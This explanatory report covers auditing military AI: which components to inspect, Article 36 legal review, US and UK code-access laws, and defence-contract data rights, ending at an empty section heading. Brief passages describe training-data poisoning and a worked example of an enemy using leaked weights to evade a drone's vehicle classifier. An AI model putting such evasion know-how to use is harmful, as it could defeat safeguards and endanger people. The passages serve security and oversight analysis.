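# Auditing the source code of military AI systems

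## What there is to inspect in a military AI system

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that carries out tasks such as recognising objects in sensor images, steering vehicles or proposing targets, usually with a component trained on examples. Armed forces use it in weapons and in the command and intelligence systems that inform decisions about weapons. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, divides it roughly into systems that advise a person and systems that can make and execute decisions without further human input. A government that buys such a system, or fears a rival's, may want an audit, in which people independent of the developers examine how the system works and what it will do.

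Source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write, is the obvious place to start, but it is only one of several things that determine a system's behaviour. The AI in a weapon is also rarely a single item. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) points out that one weapon may combine several AI components, for instance for navigation, pattern recognition, merging sensor data and predicting maintenance needs. An auditor therefore has to ask which component to inspect, and which part of it.

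### The parts of a system

A hypothetical small armed drone illustrates the separate parts. Its navigation code works out the drone's position from satellite signals and motion sensors and steers it along a route. A neural network, a program that computes its outputs using a large set of learned numbers, classifies each vehicle in the camera images as, for example, a tank, military truck or civilian car. Release logic lets the drone drop its weapon only if an operator has authorised the attack and the drone is inside a permitted area.

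The navigation code and the release logic are conventional software. A programmer wrote every rule in them, and another programmer can read and understand it. The main part of the release logic might be a single line: release = authorised AND inside_area.

A drone runs a binary, the machine-readable program that technicians install on the aircraft. A build process turns the source code into this binary. Build settings can include or exclude whole portions of the code, and the build usually adds libraries from other suppliers. An auditor who has read only the source code therefore cannot be sure that it matches what the drone runs.

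The classifier has two parts that conventional software lacks. The first is its weights, the numbers that the network learned in training and that determine its outputs. No programmer wrote them, and they are often stored in a separate file from the code. The second is the training data, in this case images of vehicles labeled by people or other programs. This data is not stored on the drone, so an auditor who has the aircraft and all its software still does not have it.

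Configuration is easy to overlook. It consists of values that engineers or operators set without changing the program, such as the coordinates of the permitted area or the score above which the drone treats a vehicle as military.

Finally, some of the system may not be on the drone. Goussac and Boulanin describe "AI as a service", in which the supplier provides continuous updates along with the product, usually through a cloud platform. The product is therefore not the fixed and finished item that traditional procurement assumes. If the invented drone's route planner ran on the supplier's servers, a defence ministry could hold a complete copy of the aircraft's software and still not have the planner, and even a copy of the planner might be out of date a week later.

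### Why identical code can behave differently

A much reduced classifier shows why the weights matter. Suppose the code takes two measurements of a vehicle, each between 0 and 1: x₁, how far its outline resembles that of a vehicle with a gun, and x₂, how hot its engine is. It computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and labels the vehicle military if s is above 0. The letters w₁, w₂ and b stand for the weights. Now a delivery van that has been driving all day comes into view, with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.9. If training produced the weights w₁ = 4, w₂ = 1 and b = −2, the score is 0.8 + 0.9 − 2 = −0.3, and the van counts as civilian. If training produced w₁ = 1, w₂ = 4 and b = −2, the score is 0.2 + 3.6 − 2 = 1.8, and the same van counts as military. The code is identical to the last character in both cases. The second network has simply learned to rely on heat, perhaps because most of the military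 vehicles in its training images had their engines running.

Configuration can change the result again. If an engineer raises the threshold from 0 to 2, the second network no longer labels the van military. But an armoured vehicle with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.5 scores only 0.9 on that network, so the drone now misses it.

Real networks chain together very many sums of this kind, with other operations between them, and their inputs are pixels, which have no convenient names. An auditor can still learn from the code how the program prepares images, what sort of network it runs and what happens to the output, but not which vehicles the network will get wrong.

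In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) base their proposals for oversight on this difference. They contrast weapons that depend on machine learning with older autonomous ones such as the Harpy, an Israeli munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar emissions and is predictable because its tracking functions are simple. Learned systems are prone to brittleness, a rapid loss of performance outside the conditions of their training data, sometimes because of variations that a person would consider irrelevant. In one hypothetical scenario, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In a less obvious case, developers train a model on many kinds of terrain but repeatedly tune it against tests in temperate Europe, and it can then perform poorly even in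 places that its training data covered.

### Four questions an audit may have to answer

People ask for audits to learn different things. A security officer wants to know whether somebody could make the system act against its owner's wishes, whether through a programming flaw, a hidden function or interference with the training data. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, warn that a model trained on a manipulated dataset may misclassify targets in ways that tests under normal conditions would not reveal. Some attacks don't touch the software. Buchan gives the example of an adversary who alters the look of a school bus so that a system mistakes it for a military transport.

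A commander is more likely to ask whether the system works reliably in the conditions where it will operate. Engineers have refined their test methods for aircraft and missiles over decades, assuming that the same inputs give the same predictable outputs. Goussac and Boulanin explain why these methods suit machine learning poorly. Formal methods, which use mathematical proof, are hard to apply to it, so evaluators rely mainly on simulations and operational tests, which give only a partial picture of how a system may fail.

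Whether armed forces can use the system lawfully is a separate question. It is framed around the armed forces because, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) stressed in a submission to the United Nations, the duty to comply with the law falls on the humans who use a system, not on the system itself. The relevant law is chiefly international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict. Bruun and Goussac (2026) add in *Collaboration without over-reliance* that compliance depends on the system, the way people use it and the circumstances. A drone with sound red lines in its code can still play a part in a violation if its crew misunderstand its limitations, so inspecting the code alone could not certify a weapon as lawful.

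The remaining question is whether the system respects an agreed limit. Such a limit may come from a contract, national policy or an agreement between states, and it may be stricter than the law. The ICRC (2026) has urged states to adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons, and Goussac and Liivoja note that military AI has no international verification regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. An auditor can check a limit only if it is stated precisely. An auditor can look in a program for a rule such as "no release without an operator's authorisation", but it is much harder to look for "meaningful human control", a phrase common in the diplomatic debate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that this phrase has no measurable criteria in fast-moving situations.

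### Which part of the drone bears on which question

In the invented drone, the navigation code most directly affects security and reliability. An auditor would look for flaws that let someone take over the aircraft with a false satellite signal or a malformed message, and for errors in the position estimate. The code also affects, less obviously, whether the drone keeps to the agreed limit, because the release logic relies on that estimate. If the estimate is 300 metres out, the drone may release its weapon outside the permitted area even though the release logic works as intended. This also matters for lawful use, since the boundary may be there to keep attacks away from a town.

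The classifier's weights and training data mainly affect reliability and lawful use. Attackers must distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and a wrong label gives the operator who authorises a strike poor information for doing so. Tampering with the data or weights is a security matter, as is any flaw in the ordinary code that loads and runs the network. The classifier does not affect compliance with the current agreed limit, because the release rule depends only on authorisation and position. If the parties changed the limit to "tanks only", compliance would depend on the weights, and auditors would need statistical evidence to check a rule they could previously have checked by reading the code.

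Source code inspection is most useful for release logic. This logic bears directly on the agreed limit, and a reviewer can look for any path through the program that reaches the release command without both conditions. It also matters for security, because an enemy might forge the authorisation message, and for reliability, because a fault might block a valid release or trigger a false one. The code is weaker evidence of lawful use, since it can show that the drone waits for an operator but not whether the operator had the time or information to judge the target.

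Configuration matters most to the questions of the agreed limit and lawful use. If the file that defines the permitted area covers an entire country, the position check is still in the code but restricts almost nothing. The binary matters to all four questions, because findings about the source code apply to the aircraft only if the installed program was built from that source. The questions raised by a service on the supplier's servers depend on what the service does. The remote route planner would raise questions of security and reliability, and an auditor could not examine it without the supplier's cooperation.

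### Legal review under Article 36

A treaty sets out a procedure for one of the four questions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. According to Buchan, more than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but a 2019 count found fewer than 20 states known to conduct such reviews. The United States and Israel are not parties but review weapons as a matter of policy.

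Article 36 prescribes no method of review. According to the ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews, a reviewer must assess a means of warfare together with its expected method of use. Reviewers therefore often approve a system with conditions. Buchan describes a hypothetical autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately otherwise. The reviewer can tell commanders about those limits. Where the technical evidence is weaker, a reviewer may restrict a system to defensive use or to predictable environments, or require direct human control at all times. If no such condition is adequate, the reviewer may refuse approval.

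The treaty does not define "weapon" or "means", which affects how much of a system a reviewer examines. Buchan reads the review as covering software that informs targeting, even when humans make the final decision, but not AI that only helps an aircraft navigate. Components critical to an attack count as part of the weapon. The better view is therefore that the invented drone's navigation code belongs in the review, even though it helps the aircraft navigate, because weapon release depends on the position it supplies.

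Reviewers are lawyers who need to foresee a weapon's effects in normal use, though Article 36 does not ask them for a technical assessment of its efficiency. Buchan therefore expects them to understand the training process, test results, computer modelling and technical specification, with experts to explain them. How much explanation is enough is disputed. Buchan argues that a good test record without a sound technical account of it "may be more luck than judgement". Simmons-Edler and colleagues would put real-world performance ahead of interpretability, because researchers have no settled standard for interpreting complex models. Their approach is more practical for a network like the drone's classifier, where a full explanation may not exist. But the approval then covers only the conditions tested, so the reviewer has to know exactly what those were.

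Suppliers hold most of this evidence. They choose the training data, the level of autonomy, the testing and the decision thresholds, such as the score in the van example, and Bruun and Goussac count all of these as relevant to lawful use. Bruun and Goussac also found that references to international humanitarian law were largely absent from the websites and recruitment pages of several major suppliers, including Anduril, Palantir, Helsing and Lockheed Martin. This is weak evidence of what the companies know internally, but it gives a buyer little reason to leave the legal assessment to them. Buchan explains that a purchasing state must in any case conduct its own review and cannot rely on the manufacturer's or another state's view of a weapon's legality.

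According to Goussac and Liivoja, trade secrets, worries about liability, classification and a shortage of technical expertise among reviewers can prevent a state from getting the information it needs. Goussac and Boulanin would address some of these obstacles in the contract, by requiring the supplier to share the documents needed for a robust legal review.

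## Deciding what access to require

A government that will not rely on its supplier's word has to decide what access to require, and the usual terms are too vague to be much help. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the US Senate in June 2026, would require "auditability" before the Pentagon could put its most consequential AI applications into operation. The clause does not specify who the auditor would be or what the auditor could open. A demand for "shared, monitored" code is just as vague unless it specifies who sees the material, what the material includes, when they see it, and whether they may only read it or also rebuild and change it.

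### The four choices

The narrowest option is to give access only to the buyer's own engineers. They know how the armed forces will use the system, but they may work for the office that wants it delivered on time. An independent auditor has less at stake. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends that the UK Ministry of Defence buy testing and validation directly from accredited outside firms, independently of the system they assess. Access could extend further, to other agencies, allied governments and the public. Each added group includes more people who might notice a fault, but also more who might leak the material or exploit it.

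The questions the audience can answer depend on the material it receives. Source code is enough to check the invented drone's release logic, but counting the classifier's mistakes on new images requires the weights. The training data may explain those mistakes, for instance if it contains hardly any pictures of tanks in deserts. Logs, the records a system makes while it runs, show what happened on actual flights. A useful log for the drone would give the software version, the position, the classifier's score and the time of the operator's authorisation. But logs cover only situations the drone has already met. They could also reveal to an enemy where a unit has been flying, so they may need tighter protection than the code.

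When to inspect depends partly on cost. A single inspection before purchase is cheapest, but its findings apply only to the version inspected. Inspecting each release keeps up with updates, provided that reviewers can finish one version before the next arrives. With continuous access to the developer's repository, which holds the code and its history, reviewers can see each change as programmers make it. "Monitored" can mean watching changes to the code or watching how the system behaves in service. A buyer may need both, because a classifier can get worse when the season changes even if nobody has touched the software, and a programmer can add a hidden function that never shows up in ordinary use.

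The last choice is what people may do with the material. A cautious supplier might let reviewers read the code on a computer at its premises and take nothing away. Reviewers who may also build the program can compare the result with the installed binary and run experiments, such as cutting off the satellite signal in a simulation. The right to change the code matters most to a buyer who wants to repair a fault without waiting for the supplier. For a neural network, engineers need legal permission as well as the weights to train the classifier further on new images, and they also need the original data and training code to retrain it from the beginning.

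### What existing laws and policies require

The broadest US law on sharing code excludes most weapons. US Congress' *Source Code Harmonization and Reuse in Information Technology Act* (2024), known as the SHARE IT Act, requires federal agencies to keep their custom-developed code in a public or private repository that federal employees can use. Custom-developed code is code that contractors write for an agency, that the federal government fully funds, or that federal employees write as part of their jobs. It does not include commercial software. Agencies must also store the documentation and anything else needed to build, test and deploy the code, and in new contracts they must acquire the right for the whole government to use and modify it. In principle, one agency could then repair and rebuild another's program.

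The Act exempts classified code and code developed primarily for a national security system. US law uses that term for systems such as weapons, command and control, and intelligence, but not for routine business such as payroll. The Act also exempts code that intelligence agencies develop from its sharing duties. Agencies have to report their exemptions each year with a brief justification, which might at least have shown Congress how much code stays closed. But one paragraph puts national security code outside the whole Act, while another requires reports on code exempted under that same provision, so a defence official could argue that no report is due.

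A year later, section 6602 of US Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the annual US defence policy law, gave the intelligence agencies a more limited duty. The text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. By December 18, 2026, the intelligence community's chief information officer must identify the commonly used AI systems that other agencies could most easily reuse. Each agency's chief AI officer must then adopt a policy to promote sharing those systems' custom-developed code, models and weights with other intelligence agencies that rely on common AI systems. The duty covers both systems an agency bought and those it built. This matters for weapons because intelligence agencies help to run some of the software that finds targets.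 Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as a developer of Project Maven, an American command and targeting system.

Section 6602 requires agencies to adopt a policy that promotes sharing code, but only "to the extent practical" and in ways that protect intelligence sources and methods. The recipients are fellow users, who have no duty to review the code. The chief information officer must also offer agencies model contract terms on data rights, but Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, points out that agencies do not have to use them. An agency that signs a contract without the right to pass on the code will have little to share. Toh also notes that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the Army, which may leave the government with little custom-developed code. According to Defense Daily, the Senate Armed Services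 Committee's version of the next defence bill would make government-purpose rights the default for non-commercial products.

Section 1533 of the same Act relies on testing instead. It requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a team, under the department's chief digital and AI officer, to assess AI models. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) lists deadlines of June 2026 for the team, June 2027 for a standard assessment framework, and January 2028 for assessments of all major AI systems. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and rules for documenting how developers made a model. The section does not mention source code or weights, but the team may add any element it considers appropriate, so it could ask for them.

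The definition of a "major" system leaves a bigger gap for weapons. It covers only systems with at least 500 users in the department each year, regardless of how many people they could kill. That threshold suits office software better than munitions. If 60 crews of three flew the invented drone, it would have 180 users, and the department would not have to assess it under this section.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, advises officials to consider access to data, algorithms and the resulting models throughout a system's life. That covers nearly everything an auditor of a machine-learning system might want. Contracts should make clear who owns the intellectual property in the data, algorithms, models and tests. Officials should also check whether foreign export controls could prevent the ministry from maintaining,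 modifying or upgrading the system.

All of this depends on the word "should", which JSP 936 defines as recommended good practice, whereas "must" marks a compulsory requirement. A project team could consider access, fail to get it and still comply. CSIS describes the directive as giving the ministry a right of access to weights, training data and evaluation code, and warns that the right depends on the supplier's cooperation. Even with that warning, the description seems too generous, because the directive gives the ministry no right against a supplier. Only a contract can do that, and according to CSIS, the ministry's standard contract conditions suit patents, designs and technical documents better than weights or training data.

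Governments can also ask for a description of a system instead of the system itself. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bynum of Oregon offered in June, would bar the Pentagon from buying AI unless the contractor supplied a "functional bill of materials". This is a machine-readable inventory of the models, software libraries, datasets and hardware in a system, with the supplier and version of each model. It would also record who changed each component, when and why, and the contractor would have to be able to deliver an updated copy within 48 hours of a request. An auditor could learn from the inventory that the drone's classifier began as a commercial model from another country, or that someone replaced it last week, but could not find programming errors this way.

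### Opening the system or agreeing on tests

Researchers disagree about whether anyone outside the owning state needs access. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that outside access is needed. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, say that existing AI commitments rely on self-verification, which they consider inadequate for military systems. They want several parties to verify a system together, under agreements that protect sensitive information and specify which components, such as weights, code, training data and logs, the parties can share for inspection. They would add monitoring to check that dangerous capabilities are absent. They leave the choice of components, and who may inspect them, to negotiation.

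Inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same, and experts could check the measurement against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. They also don't think that interpreting the network can yet settle whether a system will behave harmfully, so even an inspector with a complete copy of the weights would have to rely heavily on tests.

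Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that states first agree on common standards for validating AI weapons, including performance benchmarks, thresholds for how well a system must work in unfamiliar conditions, and records of known failures. Each government would then validate its own systems with its own staff. Sensitive details would stay secret, which makes the proposal much easier for a defence ministry to accept. A voluntary consortium of states would revise the standards as weapons changed, much as engineers revise internet protocols.

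The proposal is weak when one state has to believe another's test results. Suppose the standard allows the drone's classifier to label at most 2 percent of civilian vehicles as military, measured in forest, desert and city, and a government reports 1.1 percent. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the testers chose easy images, trained the network on the test images beforehand, or tested a different version from the one in service. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that the consortium could coordinate audits and verify compliance, but it is hard to see how it could verify anything without seeing part of the system, or at least watching a test. Their proposal is more convincing as a way for each state to hold its own suppliers to a demanding standard, because a ministry gains from a good desert test whether or not a rival believes the result. Between rivals, the main question is how much a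 state would have to reveal to make its result credible.

The proposals differ on all four choices:

| Proposal | Who gets access | To what | When | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARE IT Act | Federal employees, or everyone if the agency uses a public repository | Custom code, documentation and build materials, with weapons exempt | Continuously | Read, rebuild and change |
| Section 6602 | Other intelligence agencies | Custom code, models and weights | Up to each agency's policy | Reuse, on terms not specified |
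| Section 1533 | Defence department assessors | Documentation and test results | First assessments by January 2028 | Assess performance |
| JSP 936 | UK Ministry of Defence | Data, algorithms and models, as a recommendation | Throughout the system's life | Maintain, modify and upgrade |
| Bynum amendment | US defence department | An inventory and change history | Before a contract, then within 48 hours of a request | Read the inventory |
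| Fujimoto and Benz | Parties to an agreement | Components that the parties agree to share | Not specified | Inspect |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Each state's own staff | Whatever national testers need | As standards and systems change | Test against common standards |

None of these texts proposes letting outside reviewers both continuously see the code, weights, data and logs of military AI and rebuild the system themselves. Fujimoto and Benz come closest, because they name all four kinds of material and want more than one party to inspect them, but they do not discuss rebuilding. A fuller proposal may exist elsewhere. Combining these texts would not produce one, because the law that grants the broadest rights to rebuild and change code exempts weapons.

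### Whether sharing makes a system safer

Politicians have mostly defended sharing as a way to save money. Congressman Nick Langworthy, a sponsor of the SHARE IT Act, put federal spending on software development at about $6 billion a year and complained that agencies pay contractors to recreate programs the government already has. That figure, given in the Office of Congressman Langworthy's *Langworthy, Cruz Legislation to End Wasteful Federal Spending on Redundant Software*, is total spending, not an estimate of the waste. For an audit, sharing matters more because reviewers can examine a shared component once and more thoroughly. If ten kinds of drone use the same code to check whether they are inside the permitted area, a ministry can assign its best people to review that code.

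But the result of that work may not hold when the component is reused in another system. Code that works with one drone's position sensor may fail with another sensor that reports its data half a second late. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to analyse such differences when they move AI from one operational system to another with different hardware or inputs. Before anyone reuses a model, the person who owns the risk must also have enough information about the model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses.

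Letting more people read the code also helps less than advocates tend to assume. In 2014 security researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption library used by a large share of the world's secure websites. The faulty code had been public for two years. Even when code is open to read, someone with the right skills has to spend time reviewing it, and US Congress authorised no extra money for the SHARE IT Act. A small paid team with a specific task, such as finding every path to the release command, may well find more problems than a thousand federal employees who have permission to look.

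The most obvious risk is a leak. Every agency that holds a copy has its own staff, contractors and computers for an attacker to target, and weights are convenient to steal because they may be a single file. Toh warns that an adversary with access to a model may also be able to reconstruct personal data from its training set, and the same could be true of secret surveillance images. JSP 936 deals with this by giving a model at least the same classification as the data used to develop it. That is prudent, but it leaves fewer people able to review the model. Congress told intelligence agencies to promote sharing weights and, in the same Act, ordered the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026)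 records. The bill in the US Senate would require contractors that supply frontier models to report a theft of weights within 72 hours.

How much a leak helps an attacker depends on which part of the system gets out. For example, the simple classifier that had learned to rely on heat used the score s = x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, with x₁ for the vehicle's outline and x₂ for the heat of its engine. An armoured vehicle with x₁ = 0.9 counts as military only if 0.9 + 4x₂ − 2 is above 0, so x₂ must be above 0.275. An enemy who has the weights can work this out on paper and insulate the engine until the heat reading drops to 0.25. The score is then −0.1, and the drone classifies the vehicle as civilian. The same principle applies to real networks, though the calculation requires a computer.

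An enemy who learns the drone's release logic, which requires an operator's authorisation and a position inside the permitted area, gains very little as long as the authorisation depends on a secret key. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have designed ciphers on the assumption that the enemy knows everything about the method except the key. Technicians can quickly replace a leaked key, but the owner of a leaked classifier has to train a new one, which may have the same weaknesses if it learns from the same images.

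Secrecy protects a fielded weapon less well than it protects a prototype. A drone carries its binary and weights into enemy territory, and some drones will crash there intact enough to examine. Encryption and tamper-resistant hardware can delay the enemy, but a designer should assume that the software will eventually become known. This weakens the case for hiding the code from the government's own auditors, who could be left unable to study software that the enemy can. It doesn't justify publishing the code, because even a year's delay can matter in a war.

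Shared code can also spread a fault. Suppose ten drone types each have separately written position code, with a 10 percent chance of a serious fault in each. On average one type will be faulty, and if the faults are independent, the chance that all ten are faulty is one in ten billion. If all ten instead use the same code, and better review cuts the chance of a fault to 2 percent, the average falls to 0.2 faulty types, but there is a 2 percent chance that the whole fleet has the same fault. In practice programmers make similar mistakes, so the chance that all ten separately written versions are faulty is higher than one in ten billion. Even so, a commander might reasonably prefer more faults in total to a small chance of losing every drone at once.

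An inventory like the one in the Bynum amendment would limit the damage, because the ministry could find every system with the faulty component and repair them together. But a list of every library in every weapon would also help an attacker, and the amendment calls for strict access controls on the inventories.

For the invented drone, these arguments support different access to different parts. Independent auditors and other agencies that use the release logic and position code could receive both at each software release, with the right to build and test them. The weights and training data are better restricted to a few cleared testers, who can run the classifier as often as they like but cannot take copies away. Investigators need the logs when something goes wrong, and few other people do. The public has the weakest claim to the code, but a ministry could publish the release rule and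 the test standards at little risk. Outsiders could then debate whether it is acceptable to misclassify 2 percent of civilian vehicles.

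## Writing access to code into a defence contract

A recommendation about access binds a supplier only if it is in the contract. For Pentagon contracts, the relevant rules are in Part 227 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Contracting officers have used a rewritten Part 227 since February 1, 2026, under the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*. (The Department of Defense now also uses the name Department of War.) The rewrite applies until the department rescinds it or incorporates it into the permanent regulation.

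The government needs a copy of the code and a licence to use it, and the contract deals with these separately. An auditor should worry about the copy first, although the licence, known in US contracting as data rights, gets most of the attention in Congress.

### Ordering the code

The contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, must list the software the supplier has to deliver and set a delivery schedule. Where practicable, each item gets its own line and price. Department policy is to acquire only the software and rights that the agency needs, so someone has to argue before the contract is signed that the agency needs to audit the code.

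In DFARS, "computer software" covers source code, object code (the machine-readable form), algorithms and design details. If a contract orders only "the drone's software", the supplier could argue that object code alone is enough. A better order would name the source code of each component, the build settings, the exact versions of outside libraries and the supplier's own tests.

The contract must also set the government's requirements for accepting software, and officials must not accept software that fails them. One useful requirement would be that government engineers can build the delivered source code on their own computers and produce the same program that is installed on the drone. If the build failed, the supplier would have to correct the delivery or take a lower price.

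A licence to use source code does not entitle the government to receive it unless the contract also orders its delivery. Suppose the government paid for all of the hypothetical drone's release logic, and so holds the broadest licence available, but the contract ordered only 200 finished aircraft. The government may copy, change and publish the release logic, but it has only the binary inside the drones, and the supplier has no duty to hand over the source.

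A buyer who foresees this problem can add a deferred ordering clause, which lets the government order software until three years after it accepts the last item under the contract or the contract ends, whichever is later. The clause covers only software first created under that contract, so the government can't use it to order navigation code that the supplier wrote years earlier. The ordering period may also be too short. If the department accepted its last drone in June 2028, it could order the release logic until June 2031, but it might fly the drone until 2040.

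### The Chinook Mk3

The United Kingdom's purchase of eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters is the best-known example of a contract that left out the software evidence. The Ministry of Defence ordered them from Boeing in 1995 for about £259 million and planned to have them in service in 1998. The National Audit Office (2008) found in *Chinook Mk3 Helicopters* that Boeing delivered the helicopters and met the terms of its contract, but the contract had not secured the documentation and code that British specialists needed to analyse the cockpit software against UK safety standards.

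Without that analysis the ministry could not certify the helicopters for normal operations. It limited pilots to flying above 500 feet and clear of cloud, where they could navigate by sight instead of trusting the displays. That made the aircraft useless for the special forces missions the ministry had bought them for.

In 2007 the ministry gave up on certifying the new cockpit and decided to convert the helicopters to an older standard that it already knew how to approve. The expected total cost rose to more than £422 million, or over £50 million per helicopter, and the aircraft would enter service more than ten years late. The ministry had no way to show that the original software was safe, though nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Once the contract was signed, the ministry had little power to make anyone supply the evidence it needed.

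Missing code was one cause, but the ministry had also made the software harder to approve by specifying a mixture of analogue and digital instruments unique to these eight aircraft. A military AI system can easily have the same problem, because a classifier trained for one customer's drone may have no other user whose test results could support its approval.

### Which licence the government gets

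Once the contract requires delivery of the code, the licence generally depends on who paid to develop it. Officials should decide the licence for the smallest part of the software they can practicably separate, down to a single subroutine, so one program can carry several licences.

| Licence | When it applies | What the government may do | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government alone paid | Use, change and disclose the code for any purpose | Permanent |
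| Government-purpose rights | The government and the supplier both paid | Anything within government; share outside it for government work, but not for commercial use | Normally five years, then unlimited rights |
| Restricted rights | The supplier alone paid | Run the program on one computer at a time, modify it, and share it with contractors for listed tasks | No fixed end |
| Small-business research rights | The code comes from a federal small-business research contract | The same as restricted rights | 20 years, then permanent government-purpose rights |
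| Commercial licence | The software is commercial | Whatever the supplier's usual public licence allows | Set by that licence |

"Who paid" has a technical meaning. If a supplier charges development to its general overhead, the work counts as privately funded, even though the government may reimburse part of that overhead through the prices of other contracts. But if a supplier agrees to write the release logic for a fixed price of $1 million and spends $1.3 million, the extra $300,000 does not make the work a joint investment.

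Government-purpose rights suit an audit well. The government can give the code to an outside reviewer, a competing supplier or an allied government if export and security rules allow it and the recipient accepts limits on use and disclosure. The five-year period is negotiable and starts when the parties sign the contract that required the development.

Restricted rights are narrower, but they don't rule out an independent review, because the government may share the code with a contractor that helps it oversee a programme. This "covered Government support contractor" must give impartial advice and have no affiliation with the main supplier or its direct competitors on the programme. The standard nondisclosure agreement forbids recipients to decompile the program (reconstruct readable code from the binary), so a reviewer who works under that agreement and receives only a binary can't do much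 with it.

The rule of one computer at a time is a more surprising obstacle. Suppose a security team wants to send a billion malformed messages to the navigation program, and a single computer can process 100 a second. The test would take about 116 days on one machine but 28 hours on a hundred. The contract can allow more machines, but whoever writes it has to think to include that.

Small-business research is an exception to the principle that the government's rights in code depend on how much of the work it funds. Under the Small Business Innovation Research programme and the related technology transfer programme, the government may fund all of the work and still receive only restricted rights in the code for 20 years from the contract award. The same protection covers later work that builds on the research, even if another budget funds it. Officials may negotiate for wider rights only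 after the award, and they may not make the award depend on the firm's agreement.

### Markings and challenges

In its bid, a supplier must list the software it intends to deliver with less than unlimited rights, the licence it claims for each item and the basis for the claim. If it leaves out the list and doesn't provide it when given a chance to correct the omission, it cannot receive the contract.

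Officials may not reject a bid merely because the supplier restricts code it paid for, or require the supplier to give up more than the standard rights as a condition of award. They may, however, consider the effect of the restrictions when they compare bids. If two companies offer equally good drones, but ten agencies can study the first company's navigation code while the second's is tied to one computer, a buyer who cares about audits can score the first bid higher. Comparing bids this way is probably the buyer's best opportunity to obtain wider access.

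On delivery, the supplier marks each restricted item with a standard legend. If it forgets, the government may presume that it can disclose the code freely, though the supplier has six months to ask permission to add the legend. A marking is only a claim, and the government can challenge it:

1. The contracting officer may ask for a written explanation and supporting records, which suppliers must keep.
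2. If there are reasonable grounds to doubt the claim, the officer sends a written challenge. The supplier has 60 days to respond, or longer if it asks for an extension.
3. The officer issues a final decision, normally within 60 days of the response.
4. The supplier can appeal. The government must respect the marking until the appeal ends, unless the head of the agency finds that urgent or compelling circumstances require otherwise.

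The government can usually begin a challenge up to six years after delivery or final payment, whichever is later. Needing the code is not a ground for a challenge, so an auditor who suspects a fatal flaw in properly marked navigation code has to negotiate for wider rights. An old invoice showing that the Army paid for the code would support a challenge.

A supplier's restrictions on commercial products are harder to challenge. The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War tells officials to presume that the supplier developed these products entirely at its own expense, so the government has to produce evidence to the contrary and cannot win merely because the supplier failed to answer. Even a successful challenge changes only what the government may do with its copy of the source code, so the government still has no copy if the contract never ordered one.

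### The invented drone under these rules

Suppose the department signs a contract for the hypothetical drone on March 1, 2027, under the current rules, and orders the source code of all the drone's conventional software.

The supplier paid for the navigation code itself, so the government receives restricted rights. A qualified support contractor can look for flaws in the position estimate. But without the supplier's permission, an agency may transfer the program to another agency only if it destroys its own copies. Several agencies that fly the drone therefore could not each keep a copy and review it separately unless the department negotiated a broader licence.

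The department and the supplier shared the cost of the software that combines the drone's sensor readings. Any federal agency can study it, and so can outside auditors who accept the nondisclosure terms. If the parties keep the normal five-year period, the government will gain unlimited rights on March 1, 2032.

The government paid for the release logic and has unlimited rights in it. Those rights would allow the department to publish the line `release = authorised AND inside_area`, although security rules might prevent it. But the privately funded navigation code supplies the value of `inside_area`. A member of the public reading that line could see that the drone checks its position, but not whether it calculates that position correctly. An auditor needs access to both components, under two different licences, to determine that.

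If a small firm had instead written the release logic under a research contract signed on the same day, its protection would last until March 1, 2047. The department could still have its own staff or a qualified contractor review the logic, but it could not publish the code without the firm's agreement.

The classifier began as a commercial image-recognition model. Its supplier's usual licence governs the software and may allow the department to run the model but not to inspect it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, as some do, anyone can download and test it. Otherwise the department has to negotiate for access or rely on testing the model from the outside.

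The department can use tests to learn about code it cannot freely share. When a contract specifies tests or analyses as part of the work, the government receives unlimited rights in the resulting data. It could order a trial of the navigation system with a jammed satellite signal and give the results to every agency, even though the navigation code remained under restricted rights. The results would cover only the conditions tested, though the Chinook buyers had even less information.

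### Weights and training data

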